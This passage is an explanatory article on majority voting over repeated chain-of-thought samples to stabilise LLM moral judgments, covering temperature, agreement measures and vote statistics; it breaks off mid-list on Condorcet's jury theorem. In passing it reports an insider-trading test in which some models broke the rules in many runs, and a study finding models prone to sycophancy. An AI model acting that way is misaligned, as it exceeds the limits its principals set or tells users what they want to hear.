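# Sampling several chain-of-thought answers to stabilise LLM moral judgments

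## How a model is asked for a moral judgment several times

A large language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time, usually choosing each one partly at random. People ask chatbots like ChatGPT, which run on these models, moral questions such as whether they treated a friend badly or whether a lie was justified. Because of the randomness, the model can give a different verdict when asked the same question again. One remedy is majority voting, in which the developer asks the question several times, has the model reason in writing each time, and keeps the most common verdict.

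In a dilemma from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault, the narrator's girlfriend asks for a cup of Earl Grey. She often suffers severe anxiety after caffeine, so the narrator asks if she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it, and she is upset at feeling judged. A model might answer "no one at fault" on one run and, from exactly the same input, "narrator at fault" on the next, because the girlfriend is an adult and can choose her own tea. These two runs are invented, but real models also change their verdicts between runs. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge the tea story and 2,938 other Reddit dilemmas three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of dilemmas. DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%, which means its verdicts varied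 in roughly one dilemma in seven.

A model's moral advice can influence people's judgments even when it is inconsistent. In December 2022, for *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the newly released ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received answers arguing for both sides. The wording of their questions varied, so chance alone may not explain the contradiction. They then showed each participant in an experiment one of the answers. When the sacrifice meant pushing a stranger off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority's judgment, yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it.

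### Getting a verdict that someone can count

Many tests force the model to choose. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran an experiment about a self-driving car whose brakes fail, in which the model must reply with only "Case 1" or "Case 2". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allow five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is no verdict. About a fifth of the replies that Oh and Demberg got from LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small, older model from Meta, picked neither case, typically saying that it could not choose. Anyone tallying the replies has to decide whether to discard such refusals or count them as answers.

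A rating scale records how strongly a model favours a course of action, as well as which one it favours. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had ten recent models rate two opposed courses of action from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The difference between the average ratings, expressed on a scale from −1 to 1, was taken as the model's stance. Researchers can average repeated ratings instead of taking a vote.

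Free-form advice is closest to what ordinary users see, but it is the hardest to classify. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the story and had another model sort the replies into the five verdicts, the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of replies reached no verdict. The sorting may explain some of the drop, since two people who classified 100 of the replies agreed on only 66.1%. Agreement was much higher in Huang's free-text version, where judge models from two different families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. But Huang had asked for a choice between two described courses of action, so the replies usually contained a decision.

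### Chain of thought and temperature

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it gives its answer. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) includes a worked example about which of two acts is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards, loving one's newborn son or inviting the class to the home of a new girl who is embarrassed to live in a trailer park. In the worked answer, loving the baby is healthy and so not wrong, while the visit is wrong because it will embarrass the girl in front of everyone. The answer then gives the matching multiple-choice letter. Researchers can put worked answers like this before a new question as a pattern, or simply tell the model to think step by step. The prompt in *OMIT the Action* (2026) uses the second method and requires a last line reading "ANSWER: yes" or "ANSWER: no", which lets a program find the verdict without interpreting the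 reasoning.

It matters whether a model gives its reasons before or after its verdict, because reasons written afterwards cannot have shaped the verdict. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparison on unaltered stories, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, while three runs of an unchanged prompt failed to agree in 8.3% of cases. Many current models also have a built-in "thinking mode", and the amount of reasoning it produces varies widely. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, used light thinking settings on models from five providers and measured an average of 33 tokens (word-fragments) of reasoning per call for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

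Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the likelier token approaches 100%. Two runs can therefore differ by a few words early on ("she is an adult" in one, "he was worried" in the other), and that difference can lead the rest of the reasoning to a different verdict.

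Setting the temperature to 0 does not quite remove the variation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) attributes this to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and silent updates to the model, and recommends repeat runs even at temperature 0. Madur took three samples per scenario in ten configurations, several of them at temperature 0, and found that the yes-or-no verdict varied in 0 to 7 of 100 scenarios, depending on the configuration.

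Temperature can also change the balance between verdicts, which matters more for voting. In an insider-trading test that *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) repeats at several temperatures, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. If each run counted as a vote, the majority would switch from following the rules to breaking them. The majority at 0.6 is narrow, given that repeated batches at a single temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, but any report of a model's majority verdict still needs to state the temperature.

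### The vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting over chains of thought. Applied to a moral question, it goes like this:

1. Write a prompt that makes the model reason before it answers.
2. Run the prompt *m* times at a temperature above zero, each time from a clean start, so that no run has another run's answer in front of it.
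3. Extract the verdict from each sample and set the reasoning aside. Call the verdicts *a*₁ to *a*ₘ.
4. Return the verdict with the most votes.

In symbols, the last step is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term inside the sum is 1 when sample *i* gave verdict *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is a count, and "arg max" picks the verdict with the largest count. If five samples on the tea story give three verdicts of "no one at fault", one of "narrator at fault" and one of "other party at fault", the method returns "no one at fault" with a vote share of 0.6. A split of two, one, one and one would also produce a winner, with 40% of the vote. Ties need a separate rule. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who use the most common verdict of three runs as their reference, left out 40 scenarios because all three runs gave different verdicts. The second step can also fail because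 some services store replies and return the stored copy when the same prompt is sent again, so all five votes may come from a single sample.

The method sets the reasoning aside and counts only the verdicts because many different chains of thought can end in the same one. The count for a verdict estimates the total probability of all the chains that lead to it. A run at temperature 0 follows a single chain, which may end in a different verdict. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between them. At temperature 0 the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the correct answer, 25.

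On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, PaLM-540B (then Google's largest language model) solved 56.5% with one chain of thought at temperature 0 and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples at temperature 0.7. An early GPT-3 model for code rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, and the much smaller UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that sample, adjusted for length. This got 74.1% with PaLM, no better than a plain count. All these models are long out of date, and none of the tests involved moral judgment.

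### Why sums are a favourable case

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. Arithmetic problems fit this hypothesis well. In the problem about Henry, several lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer of 25 miles, while mistakes can produce 40, 45 or almost any other number, so the correct answer can win with well under half the votes.

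It is much less clear that moral questions work this way. Unlike two sound calculations of Henry's distance, which must agree, two careful pieces of moral reasoning can reach different verdicts because they start from different principles. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, use the example of lying. A strict deontologist, who judges acts by rules, may hold that a lie is wrong even when the truth does harm, while a utilitarian, who judges by consequences, would lie to prevent the harm. If one sample uses deontological reasoning and the next uses utilitarian reasoning, their verdicts will differ even though neither contains a mistake.

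Van Nuenen and Sachdeva go further and call correctness "undefined" in normative judgment. Many philosophers would reject that claim, and the doubt doesn't depend on it. The tea story may well have a right answer, but there is no agreed way to look it up, so nobody can repeat the check that Wang and colleagues ran on GSM8K.

The other half of the hypothesis, that errors scatter, fails when there are only two options. If the choice is "wrong" or "not wrong", every mistaken sample gives the same verdict. Voting can still help, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no general knowledge questions, it raised PaLM's score from 75.3% to 81.6%. But it helps only where the model already picks the right answer more often than the wrong one. On a yes-or-no puzzle about whether a coin is still heads-up after several flips, UL2-20B was effectively guessing, and it scored 50.4% without voting and 50.5% with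 it. If the model picks the wrong answer more often, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect for small models on hard science questions. A five-way verdict like the Reddit one leaves a little more room for errors to spread out.

### Similar methods and a confusing name

Running the model once at temperature 0 also gives a fairly steady answer and takes less compute. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call this consistency trivial because the model never explores a second path. In Henry's case, the single run followed the mistaken path.

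Another approach draws several samples and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. The score can be the probability the model assigns to the text, but Wang and colleagues found that this improved results much less than voting on the same number of samples. The scorer can also be a separate program trained to recognise good solutions. For moral questions, somebody would have to choose the standard of good moral reasoning that this program applies.

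In a debate, copies of one model read each other's reasoning and can revise their answers. Samanta and colleagues use three copies and two rounds, then take the majority answer. On mathematics and similar tasks, they found that this produced better training data than a single-round vote. However, the final votes are not independent, because each copy has read the others' reasoning.

Polling different models measures how often they agree with each other, rather than how consistent one model is. On the Reddit dilemmas, any two of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models agreed 70.8% of the time on average, which is less often than DeepSeek V3 gave the same verdict three times in a row. On the tea story, three models found no one at fault and the fourth blamed the girlfriend, a disagreement that repeated samples from any one of them might never show.

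Papers use the term "self-consistency" in different senses. Wang and colleagues gave the name to their method, which is called "majority voting" here. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use it for a measurement, here called "repeat agreement", of how often a model repeats its verdict when the identical prompt runs again. Samanta and colleagues treat that agreement as a property that training can improve. Nokhiz and colleagues use the term for stability across wordings, meaning the absence of contradictions when the same scenario is framed differently. Repeat agreement can be measured without a vote. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), for example, had 15 models reason about moral statements repeatedly at temperature 0.5 to check that their answers held steady, which they did in 25 of 30 measurements.

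The value of voting for moral advice depends on whether it makes verdicts steadier and, where human judgments supply a reference answer, more accurate. It also depends on cost, since *m* samples cost about *m* times as much as one, and on what happens to a widely held view that loses every vote. The hardest question is what agreement among samples means. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model on moral arguments that the model itself had judged. It became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it remained vulnerable to reframing and to sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They conclude that training can improve this kind of consistency without improving the moral judgment it is supposed to signal.

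## Measuring how far repeated answers agree

Votes of 15 to 0 and 8 to 7 give the same verdict, although the second could easily have gone the other way. Researchers measure this difference in several ways, and the same set of samples can look steady on one measure and unsteady on another. Suppose a model judges the tea story 15 times, choosing from five verdicts each time, and finds no one at fault in 12 samples and the narrator at fault in 3. In the formulas below, *m* is the number of samples, *K* is the number of possible verdicts, and *n*ₖ is the number of samples with verdict *k*.

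### Four measures

Vote share is the fraction of samples that gave the most common verdict:

$$V = \frac{\max_k n_k}{m}$$

For the tea story it is 12/15, or 0.8. It is the easiest measure to explain, but it ignores how the losing votes fall.

All-runs-identical agreement is stricter. A question scores 1 if every run gave the same verdict and 0 otherwise, and researchers then average over many questions. The tea story scores 0. The measure depends heavily on the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance for a dissenting verdict. Someone who drew only *r* of the *m* samples at random would find them all identical with probability

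$$I_r = \frac{\sum_k \binom{n_k}{r}}{\binom{m}{r}}$$

where the bracketed terms count the ways of choosing *r* items from a larger set. For the tea story this is 221/455, or about 0.49, with three samples and 0.26 with five. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use the same kind of count to estimate how often every one of several attempts at a programming task succeeds. One of their coding agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but it solved only 15.5% on all of five attempts. A figure from three runs is therefore not comparable with a figure from ten.

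Pairwise agreement is the probability that two different samples, picked at random, gave the same verdict:

$$A = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

The tea story gives 138/210, or about 0.66. Extra runs make this estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. With only two runs per question, the measure equals all-runs-identical agreement.

Huang sent models the same prompts twice and measured how often the answers matched. They matched in 97.5% of cases for Claude Haiku after four weeks, in 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after two weeks, and in 85.6% for a third model, Luna, after three to fourteen days. Yet Luna's average stance moved by only 0.001 on the scale from −1 to 1, because the individual changes cancelled out. A model's average can therefore stay steady even when one user has a fair chance of getting two different answers.

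Normalised entropy takes the whole spread of verdicts into account. With *p*ₖ = *n*ₖ/*m* as the share of samples that gave verdict *k*, it is

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

where a verdict with no votes adds nothing to the sum. A unanimous set scores 0 and an even split over all the options scores 1. With natural logarithms, the tea story gives (0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609) / 1.609, or about 0.31.

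Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated this from 15 samples on each of 200 Reddit dilemmas, at temperature 0.4. The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A single dissenting vote out of 15 gives 0.15, so DeepSeek's average could come from about one dissenting vote per dilemma, or from many unanimous dilemmas and a few badly split ones.

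| Votes | Possible verdicts | Vote share | All 15 identical | Pairwise agreement | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–0 | 5 | 1.00 | yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| 14–1 | 5 | 0.93 | no | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 12–3 | 5 | 0.80 | no | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 12–1–1–1 | 5 | 0.80 | no | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 12–3 | 2 | 0.80 | no | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The last three rows have the same vote share. Spreading the three dissenting votes over different verdicts raises the entropy from 0.31 to 0.45. Reducing the number of possible verdicts from five to two, with the votes unchanged, raises it from 0.31 to 0.72.

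### Agreement by chance

If a model picked at random among *K* equally likely verdicts, two samples would match with probability 1/*K* and three with probability 1/*K*². These probabilities are 50% and 25% with two options, and 20% and 4% with five. Agreement of 60% between two samples would therefore be poor on a yes-or-no question but fairly good on the five-way Reddit verdict.

The chance baseline for vote share is higher than 1/*K*, because the winner is whichever verdict came up most. Ten random picks give an average vote share of about 0.62 with two options, 0.38 with five and 0.32 with seven. With five yes-or-no samples, the vote share can't fall below 0.6, even if the answers are random.

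The number of options also complicates comparisons within one study. Madur asked each model for a yes-or-no verdict and for the ethical framework behind it, chosen from six labels. Across three samples, the framework varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the configuration, while the verdict varied in at most 7. Part of this gap may come from the form of the question, because six labels leave more room for disagreement than two. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the models are more confident in their verdicts than in their reasons.

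A common correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance, *C*, and rescales the result:

$$A_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Correcting for chance, assuming all options are equally likely, lowers the tea story's pairwise agreement from 0.66 to 0.57 with five options and to 0.31 with two. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* uses a closely related score for two-way choices, called decisiveness. If a model takes an action in a share *p* of runs, its decisiveness is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 at an even split and 1 when the model always does the same thing. At *p* = 0.8 it is 0.36, slightly above 0.31 because the pairwise formula excludes comparisons of a sample with itself.

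Assuming that every verdict is equally likely gives only a crude estimate of chance agreement. A model that answered "not at fault" 90% of the time, regardless of the story, would agree with itself in 82% of pairs. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha account for this by estimating chance agreement from how often each verdict occurs. Madur used alpha to compare five different models. It was 0.78 across all 100 scenarios with thinking off, and 0.08 on the 21 scenarios where the models' majority verdicts differed. On those 21, an average of 5.4 out of 10 pairs of models still agreed, close to the 5 expected by chance if the two possible verdicts were equally likely. A low alpha was to be expected on these scenarios because Madur had selected them for their disagreement.

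### What a few samples can establish

A vote share is an estimate. The quantity behind it, here called the true share, is the share a verdict would have if someone could go on drawing samples forever. A verdict with true share *p* comes up in all of *m* independent samples with probability *pᵐ*. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the lowest true share that a unanimous result leaves plausible, known as a one-sided 95% bound:

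$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/m}$$

If a model gives the same verdict in three samples out of three, the true share of its answers that give that verdict could still be as low as 0.37, at 95% confidence. This lower bound rises to 0.55 for five out of five and 0.82 for fifteen out of fifteen. A model that gives a verdict only 55% of the time will still give it five times in a row in about one in twenty sets of five samples. It takes 59 identical samples to support a claim that the true share is at least 0.95.

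The same kind of lower bound for the tea story, with 12 votes out of 15, is about 0.56. So a vote share of 0.8 from fifteen samples has about the same lower bound as a vote share of 1.0 from five. Developers who show users a level of agreement should also show the number of samples.

The calculation also slightly overstates the evidence from agreement, because it assumes the verdict was chosen before the count, while in practice people look at whichever verdict won. If a model is split evenly between two verdicts, the chance that five answers all give one particular verdict is 1 in 32, but the chance that all five agree on either verdict is 1 in 16.

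Averages over many questions are much more precise. With 2,939 dilemmas, the 96.1% repeat agreement that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for GPT-4.1 has a sampling error of less than one percentage point. But a single dilemma with a true split of 80 to 20 will still produce the same verdict in three runs 52% of the time, so the 4% to 13% of dilemmas on which their models' verdicts varied leaves out many others whose verdicts could have changed. Entropy can also miss this variation. If a minority verdict has a true share of 5%, it will be absent from all fifteen samples 46% of the time, and the measured entropy will be zero.

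*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) argues that tests using one prompt at one point in time are unreliable, and that testing several wordings is affordable at 100 samples each. With 100 samples, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way when answers split evenly. The margin is smaller near 0% or 100%, so if none of the 100 replies choose an option, a true share above 3% is implausible. In the dilemma about pushing a stranger off a bridge, the paper reports that OpenAI's non-reasoning models chose to push in 0% of replies on every wording, except for GPT-4o-mini on one. OpenAI's reasoning models chose to push in 43% to 71% of replies to the wordings that described the scenario.

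All these calculations assume independent samples from a model that stays the same. Samples aren't independent if some are stored copies of earlier replies, and the model can change if the provider updates it without notice. To deal with such updates, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* recommends saving the technical details returned with each reply, including a "system fingerprint", which identifies the configuration that produced the reply.

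### Sampling over several wordings

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is an early statistical treatment of repeated moral sampling. Its survey, MoralChoice, has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones, each with two possible actions. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver approaching a pedestrian can either slow down or accelerate and hit them. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The researchers gave the survey to 28 models, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

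They wanted the probability that a model chooses an action, however it words the choice. In principle this is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that expresses the choice. There are far too many possible replies to list, and some companies didn't reveal the probabilities anyway, so they estimated the sum by sampling. Each scenario appeared in six forms, made from three question templates with the two actions in either order. At temperature 1, they drew five samples per form for low-ambiguity scenarios and ten for high-ambiguity ones, which makes 30 and 60 samples per scenario. A set of rules matched each reply to an action. The estimate for action *a* is then

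$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[g(s_{z,i}) = a]$$

where *s* is the *i*th reply to form *z*, *g* is the matching step, and *M* is the number of samples per form. They dropped invalid replies and refusals from the count. If a form produced no valid reply at all, they entered 0.5 for it, so a model that kept refusing would look undecided.

The pooled probability cannot distinguish uncertainty within each form from disagreement between forms. A model that always picks the first action on three of the forms and the second on the other three has a pooled probability of 0.5, the same as a model that splits its answers evenly on every form. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also report the entropy within each form, averaged over the forms, and a consistency score, equal to 1 minus the average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between each form's distribution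 and the pooled one. The first model scores 0 on both, meaning that it is completely certain within each form and completely inconsistent across forms.

On low-ambiguity scenarios, most models strongly favoured the common-sense action. The exceptions were the smallest models, which fell into two groups on the two extra numbers. Three small OpenAI models were certain on each form but changed their answer when the form changed. Small models from Google and BigScience, an open research project, were uncertain on every form. At least seven of the 28 models firmly preferred an action that went against common sense, giving a probability of 75% or more to faking a foul in a basketball game.

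Most models were uncertain on high-ambiguity scenarios, but seven were not, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The average entropy for these seven was 0.7, which with two options means a split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions, and all four favoured refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models firm leanings that carried over to hard cases. If so, a high vote share from such a model is weak evidence that the question was easy.

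Pooling also complicates a more recent result. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a scenario in which a financial firm's AI agent must either answer a customer's question about data policies or just link to the policy. Six scored below 0.20 for decisiveness, which the paper interprets as the same prompt producing opposite verdicts about half the time. But it averages over five paraphrases before calculating the score, so a rate near one half could also come from a model that answers each paraphrase consistently but gives different answers to different paraphrases.

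### Agreement in a healthcare test

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) provide more recent figures in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of these both with and without thinking mode, for a total of 19 configurations. In the main scenarios, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has a history of, for example, smoking or heavy drinking. The model rates how responsible that patient is for the habit, the illness and missing out on the transplant. The researchers ran each configuration through every version of the scenario ten times at temperature 1, clearing the conversation between sessions.

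The measure of agreement for each configuration was the share of sessions that gave the most common rating, averaged over the versions. The median across configurations ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. Ratings on a five-point scale were most consistent for whether the patient was responsible for the habit (84%) and less consistent for whether the patient was responsible for not getting the kidney (68%).

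Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with chance baselines of 1/*K*, which is 20% for the five-point scale and 14% for the seven-point scale used in a second experiment. A fairer baseline is the share of the most common answer in ten random picks, about 38% and 32% respectively. The models are still well above these higher baselines, but by a smaller margin.

The number of points on the scale may also affect agreement. The models gave their most common rating 63% of the time when asked on the seven-point scale whether the patient was responsible for the habit, compared with 84% on the five-point scale. The scenarios differed too, but Hosseini and colleagues attribute part of the lower agreement to the larger number of ratings. Vote share treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as being as different as "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". For ratings, the average distance between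 answers would better show whether the judgment had changed.

In the same experiment, the models also chose who should get the kidney, with a random draw as one option. Most configurations chose the random draw almost every time, while Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the harmful habit.

Hosseini and colleagues treat each configuration's average as one observation in their main comparisons, because counting ten nearly identical replies as ten independent participants would overstate the significance of the results. Reporting 1,000 samples from one model as if they were a survey of 1,000 people would risk the same error.

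### Temperature zero as an alternative

A single run at temperature 0 can replace a vote only if repeated runs would all give the same verdict. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) explains that, in theory, the same prompt should always produce the same output at that setting. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's programs varied less at temperature 0 than at the default of 1, but still varied.

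Rounding causes some of this variation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how the service groups its users' requests. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much results vary when coding agents repeat a long task. They ran six combinations of model and agent software ten times each on 500 programming problems, both at temperature 0 and at the setting each model's developers recommend. At temperature 0, one agent built on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. The spread between runs was no smaller at temperature 0 than at the recommended setting for any of the six combinations. A coding agent takes many steps and reacts to the output of its tools, so small differences can grow more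 than they would in a single reply about a moral dilemma.

An appendix to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* gives insider-trading results for seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each. DeepSeek V3.1's rate at temperature 0 was 5.3%, so about 16 runs differed from the rest on exactly the same prompt. Six repeated batches of 300 runs differed by 3 to 10 points, and lowering the temperature did not shrink that gap. Most of the gap is expected from chance, since six batches of 300 independent runs typically span about 7 points if the true rate is one half. But a model that always gave the same answer at temperature 0 would show no spread.

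Temperature had a much larger effect, up to 48 points for DeepSeek. Qwen3 235B broke the rules in 1.7% of runs at temperature 0 and about 30% at 0.7 and above. Temperature had little effect on other models. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to break the rules at every temperature, and Mistral Small 3.2 broke them in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose. These results come from a single, well-known scenario that may have been in some of the models' training data.

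*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), by contrast, found that temperature made no significant difference to the values that any of four models favoured in everyday decisions. It tested temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 but compared only overall totals, so changes in individual answers could have cancelled out, as Luna's did. The two results are compatible if temperature matters mainly for certain models on certain questions, though a developer can't know in advance which ones.

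Temperature 0 isn't always available either. Madur notes that Anthropic's service doesn't allow it when extended thinking is on.

A model can give perfectly repeatable answers and still be uncertain. Suppose a model must answer the tea story with one word, and it gives "no one at fault" a probability of 51% and "narrator at fault" 49%. At temperature 0 it answers "no one at fault" every time, and so does a model that gives that verdict a probability of 99%. Both have a vote share of 1 and an entropy of 0, so agreement can't be used to identify which model was nearly undecided. Every user gets the same verdict, with no sign that the split was almost even. Sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature would at least show that the first model often gives the other verdict.

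## What a majority vote does to an unstable verdict

Suppose a model asked about a particular lie answers "wrong" in 60% of its samples and "not wrong" in the other 40%. Two users who each ask once will get the same verdict only 52% of the time. A developer can instead sample several answers and return the majority verdict. Probability theory can be used to calculate exactly how much more often users will then get the same verdict, which depends mostly on how close the original split was.

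### Two possible verdicts

Let *p* be the probability that one sample gives the verdict "wrong", and let *m*, the number of samples, be odd so that there are no ties. The probability *q* that the vote returns "wrong" is then

$$q = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *k* votes for "wrong", and the sum covers every count that makes a majority. If someone later takes a fresh vote on the same question, the two votes agree when both return "wrong" or both return "not wrong", which happens with probability

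$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If a single sample gives a verdict with probability *p* = 0.6, the probability *q* that the majority vote gives the same verdict is 0.60 with one sample, 0.68 with five and 0.79 with fifteen. Two separate replies then agree 52%, 57% and 66% of the time, respectively. So even with fifteen samples per reply, about a third of pairs of users would get contradictory advice about the lie.

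| *p* | Two single samples agree | Two votes of 5 agree | Two votes of 15 agree | Samples needed for *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 51% | 52% | 55% | about 270 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 57% | 66% | about 65 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 73% | 90% | about 15 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 89% | 99% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 98% | over 99% | 3 |

Majority voting is good at removing occasional slips. If a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, two single replies disagree 18% of the time, but two majority votes of five replies each disagree only 2% of the time. If it gives its usual verdict 55% of the time, voting over five replies barely reduces disagreement.

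To see why close cases settle so slowly, imagine adding two samples to a vote that one side leads by a single vote. The result changes only if both new samples go to the trailing side. At *p* = 0.6, this turns "not wrong" into "wrong" in 14.4% of such cases and "wrong" into "not wrong" in 9.6%, a net gain of less than five percentage points. At *p* = 0.55 the net gain is about half that. The number of samples needed for *q* = 0.95 is roughly

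$$m \approx \frac{2.7\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

so halving the distance from an even split roughly quadruples the bill. At *p* = 0.51 it takes almost 6,800 samples, and at exactly 0.5 no number is enough.

A majority vote helps least on near-even splits, which are the cases where a developer wants steadiness. GPT-4.1 already repeats its verdict on nearly all of the Reddit dilemmas, so a vote can stabilise little there, and the few remaining dilemmas will include near-even splits. The same problem affects studies that use a majority of three runs as a model's reference verdict, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva do. On a dilemma that splits 60 to 40 between two verdicts, a fresh majority of three would contradict the first one 46% of the time.

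When there are two options and a coin toss settles ties, adding one sample to an odd number doesn't make the majority vote steadier. For example, a vote of four is exactly as steady as a vote of three.

More samples make the verdict steadier, but they don't make the vote look more decisive, because the share of votes for "wrong" settles at *p*. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a user would see at least two votes on each side. With 20 samples and *p* = 0.9, this happens 61% of the time, even though the likelier verdict is almost certain to win. With only six samples and *p* = 0.6, it is already more common than a win for the likelier verdict. A developer who shows users the count should therefore expect them to see many dissenting votes even when the verdict would hardly ever change.

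### More than two verdicts

With several options, a verdict can win without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme example, where an answer that appears in only 20% of samples wins because the other 80% are all different from one another. That can't happen with five fixed verdicts and a large number of samples, but a verdict can still win with less than half of them. On a two-option question, a verdict with a true share of 40% would win only 32% of five-sample votes. Against four rivals with 15% each, it would win 55% of those votes if ties were settled at random, and practically every vote if enough samples were drawn.

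If verdict *k* wins the vote with probability *q*ₖ, two separate votes agree with probability equal to the sum of *q*ₖ² over all verdicts.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a guarantee for any number of options. Write *K* for the number of possible verdicts and γ for the gap between the true shares of the leading verdict and the runner-up. The vote returns the leading verdict with probability at least

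$$1 - (K-1)\,e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$$

The guarantee is conservative. If the true shares are 40%, 30% and three lots of 10%, the guaranteed minimum rises above 95% only at 877 samples, while a direct approximation suggests that about 190 are enough. A 55 to 45 split needs more, 270, although the lead is ten points in both cases. With five verdicts, the gap between the top two is less noisy because samples that go to the three minor verdicts don't affect it.

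Offering more than two options can also split the vote, as in elections. If 40% of samples on a Reddit dilemma find no one at fault, 30% find the narrator at fault and 30% find everyone at fault, a large vote returns "no one at fault", although 60% of the samples blame the narrator at least in part. If the developer had asked only whether the narrator was at fault, the same reasoning would probably have produced a "yes". More sampling would make either result more repeatable, but it would not show which options the developer should offer.

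### The Condorcet jury theorem

Nothing so far depends on whether the verdict is correct. The link between voting and correctness comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem concerns a majority vote between two options and has three premises:

1. One of the options is correct.
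2. Every voter has the same probability of choosing it, and that probability is above one half.
3. Whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.

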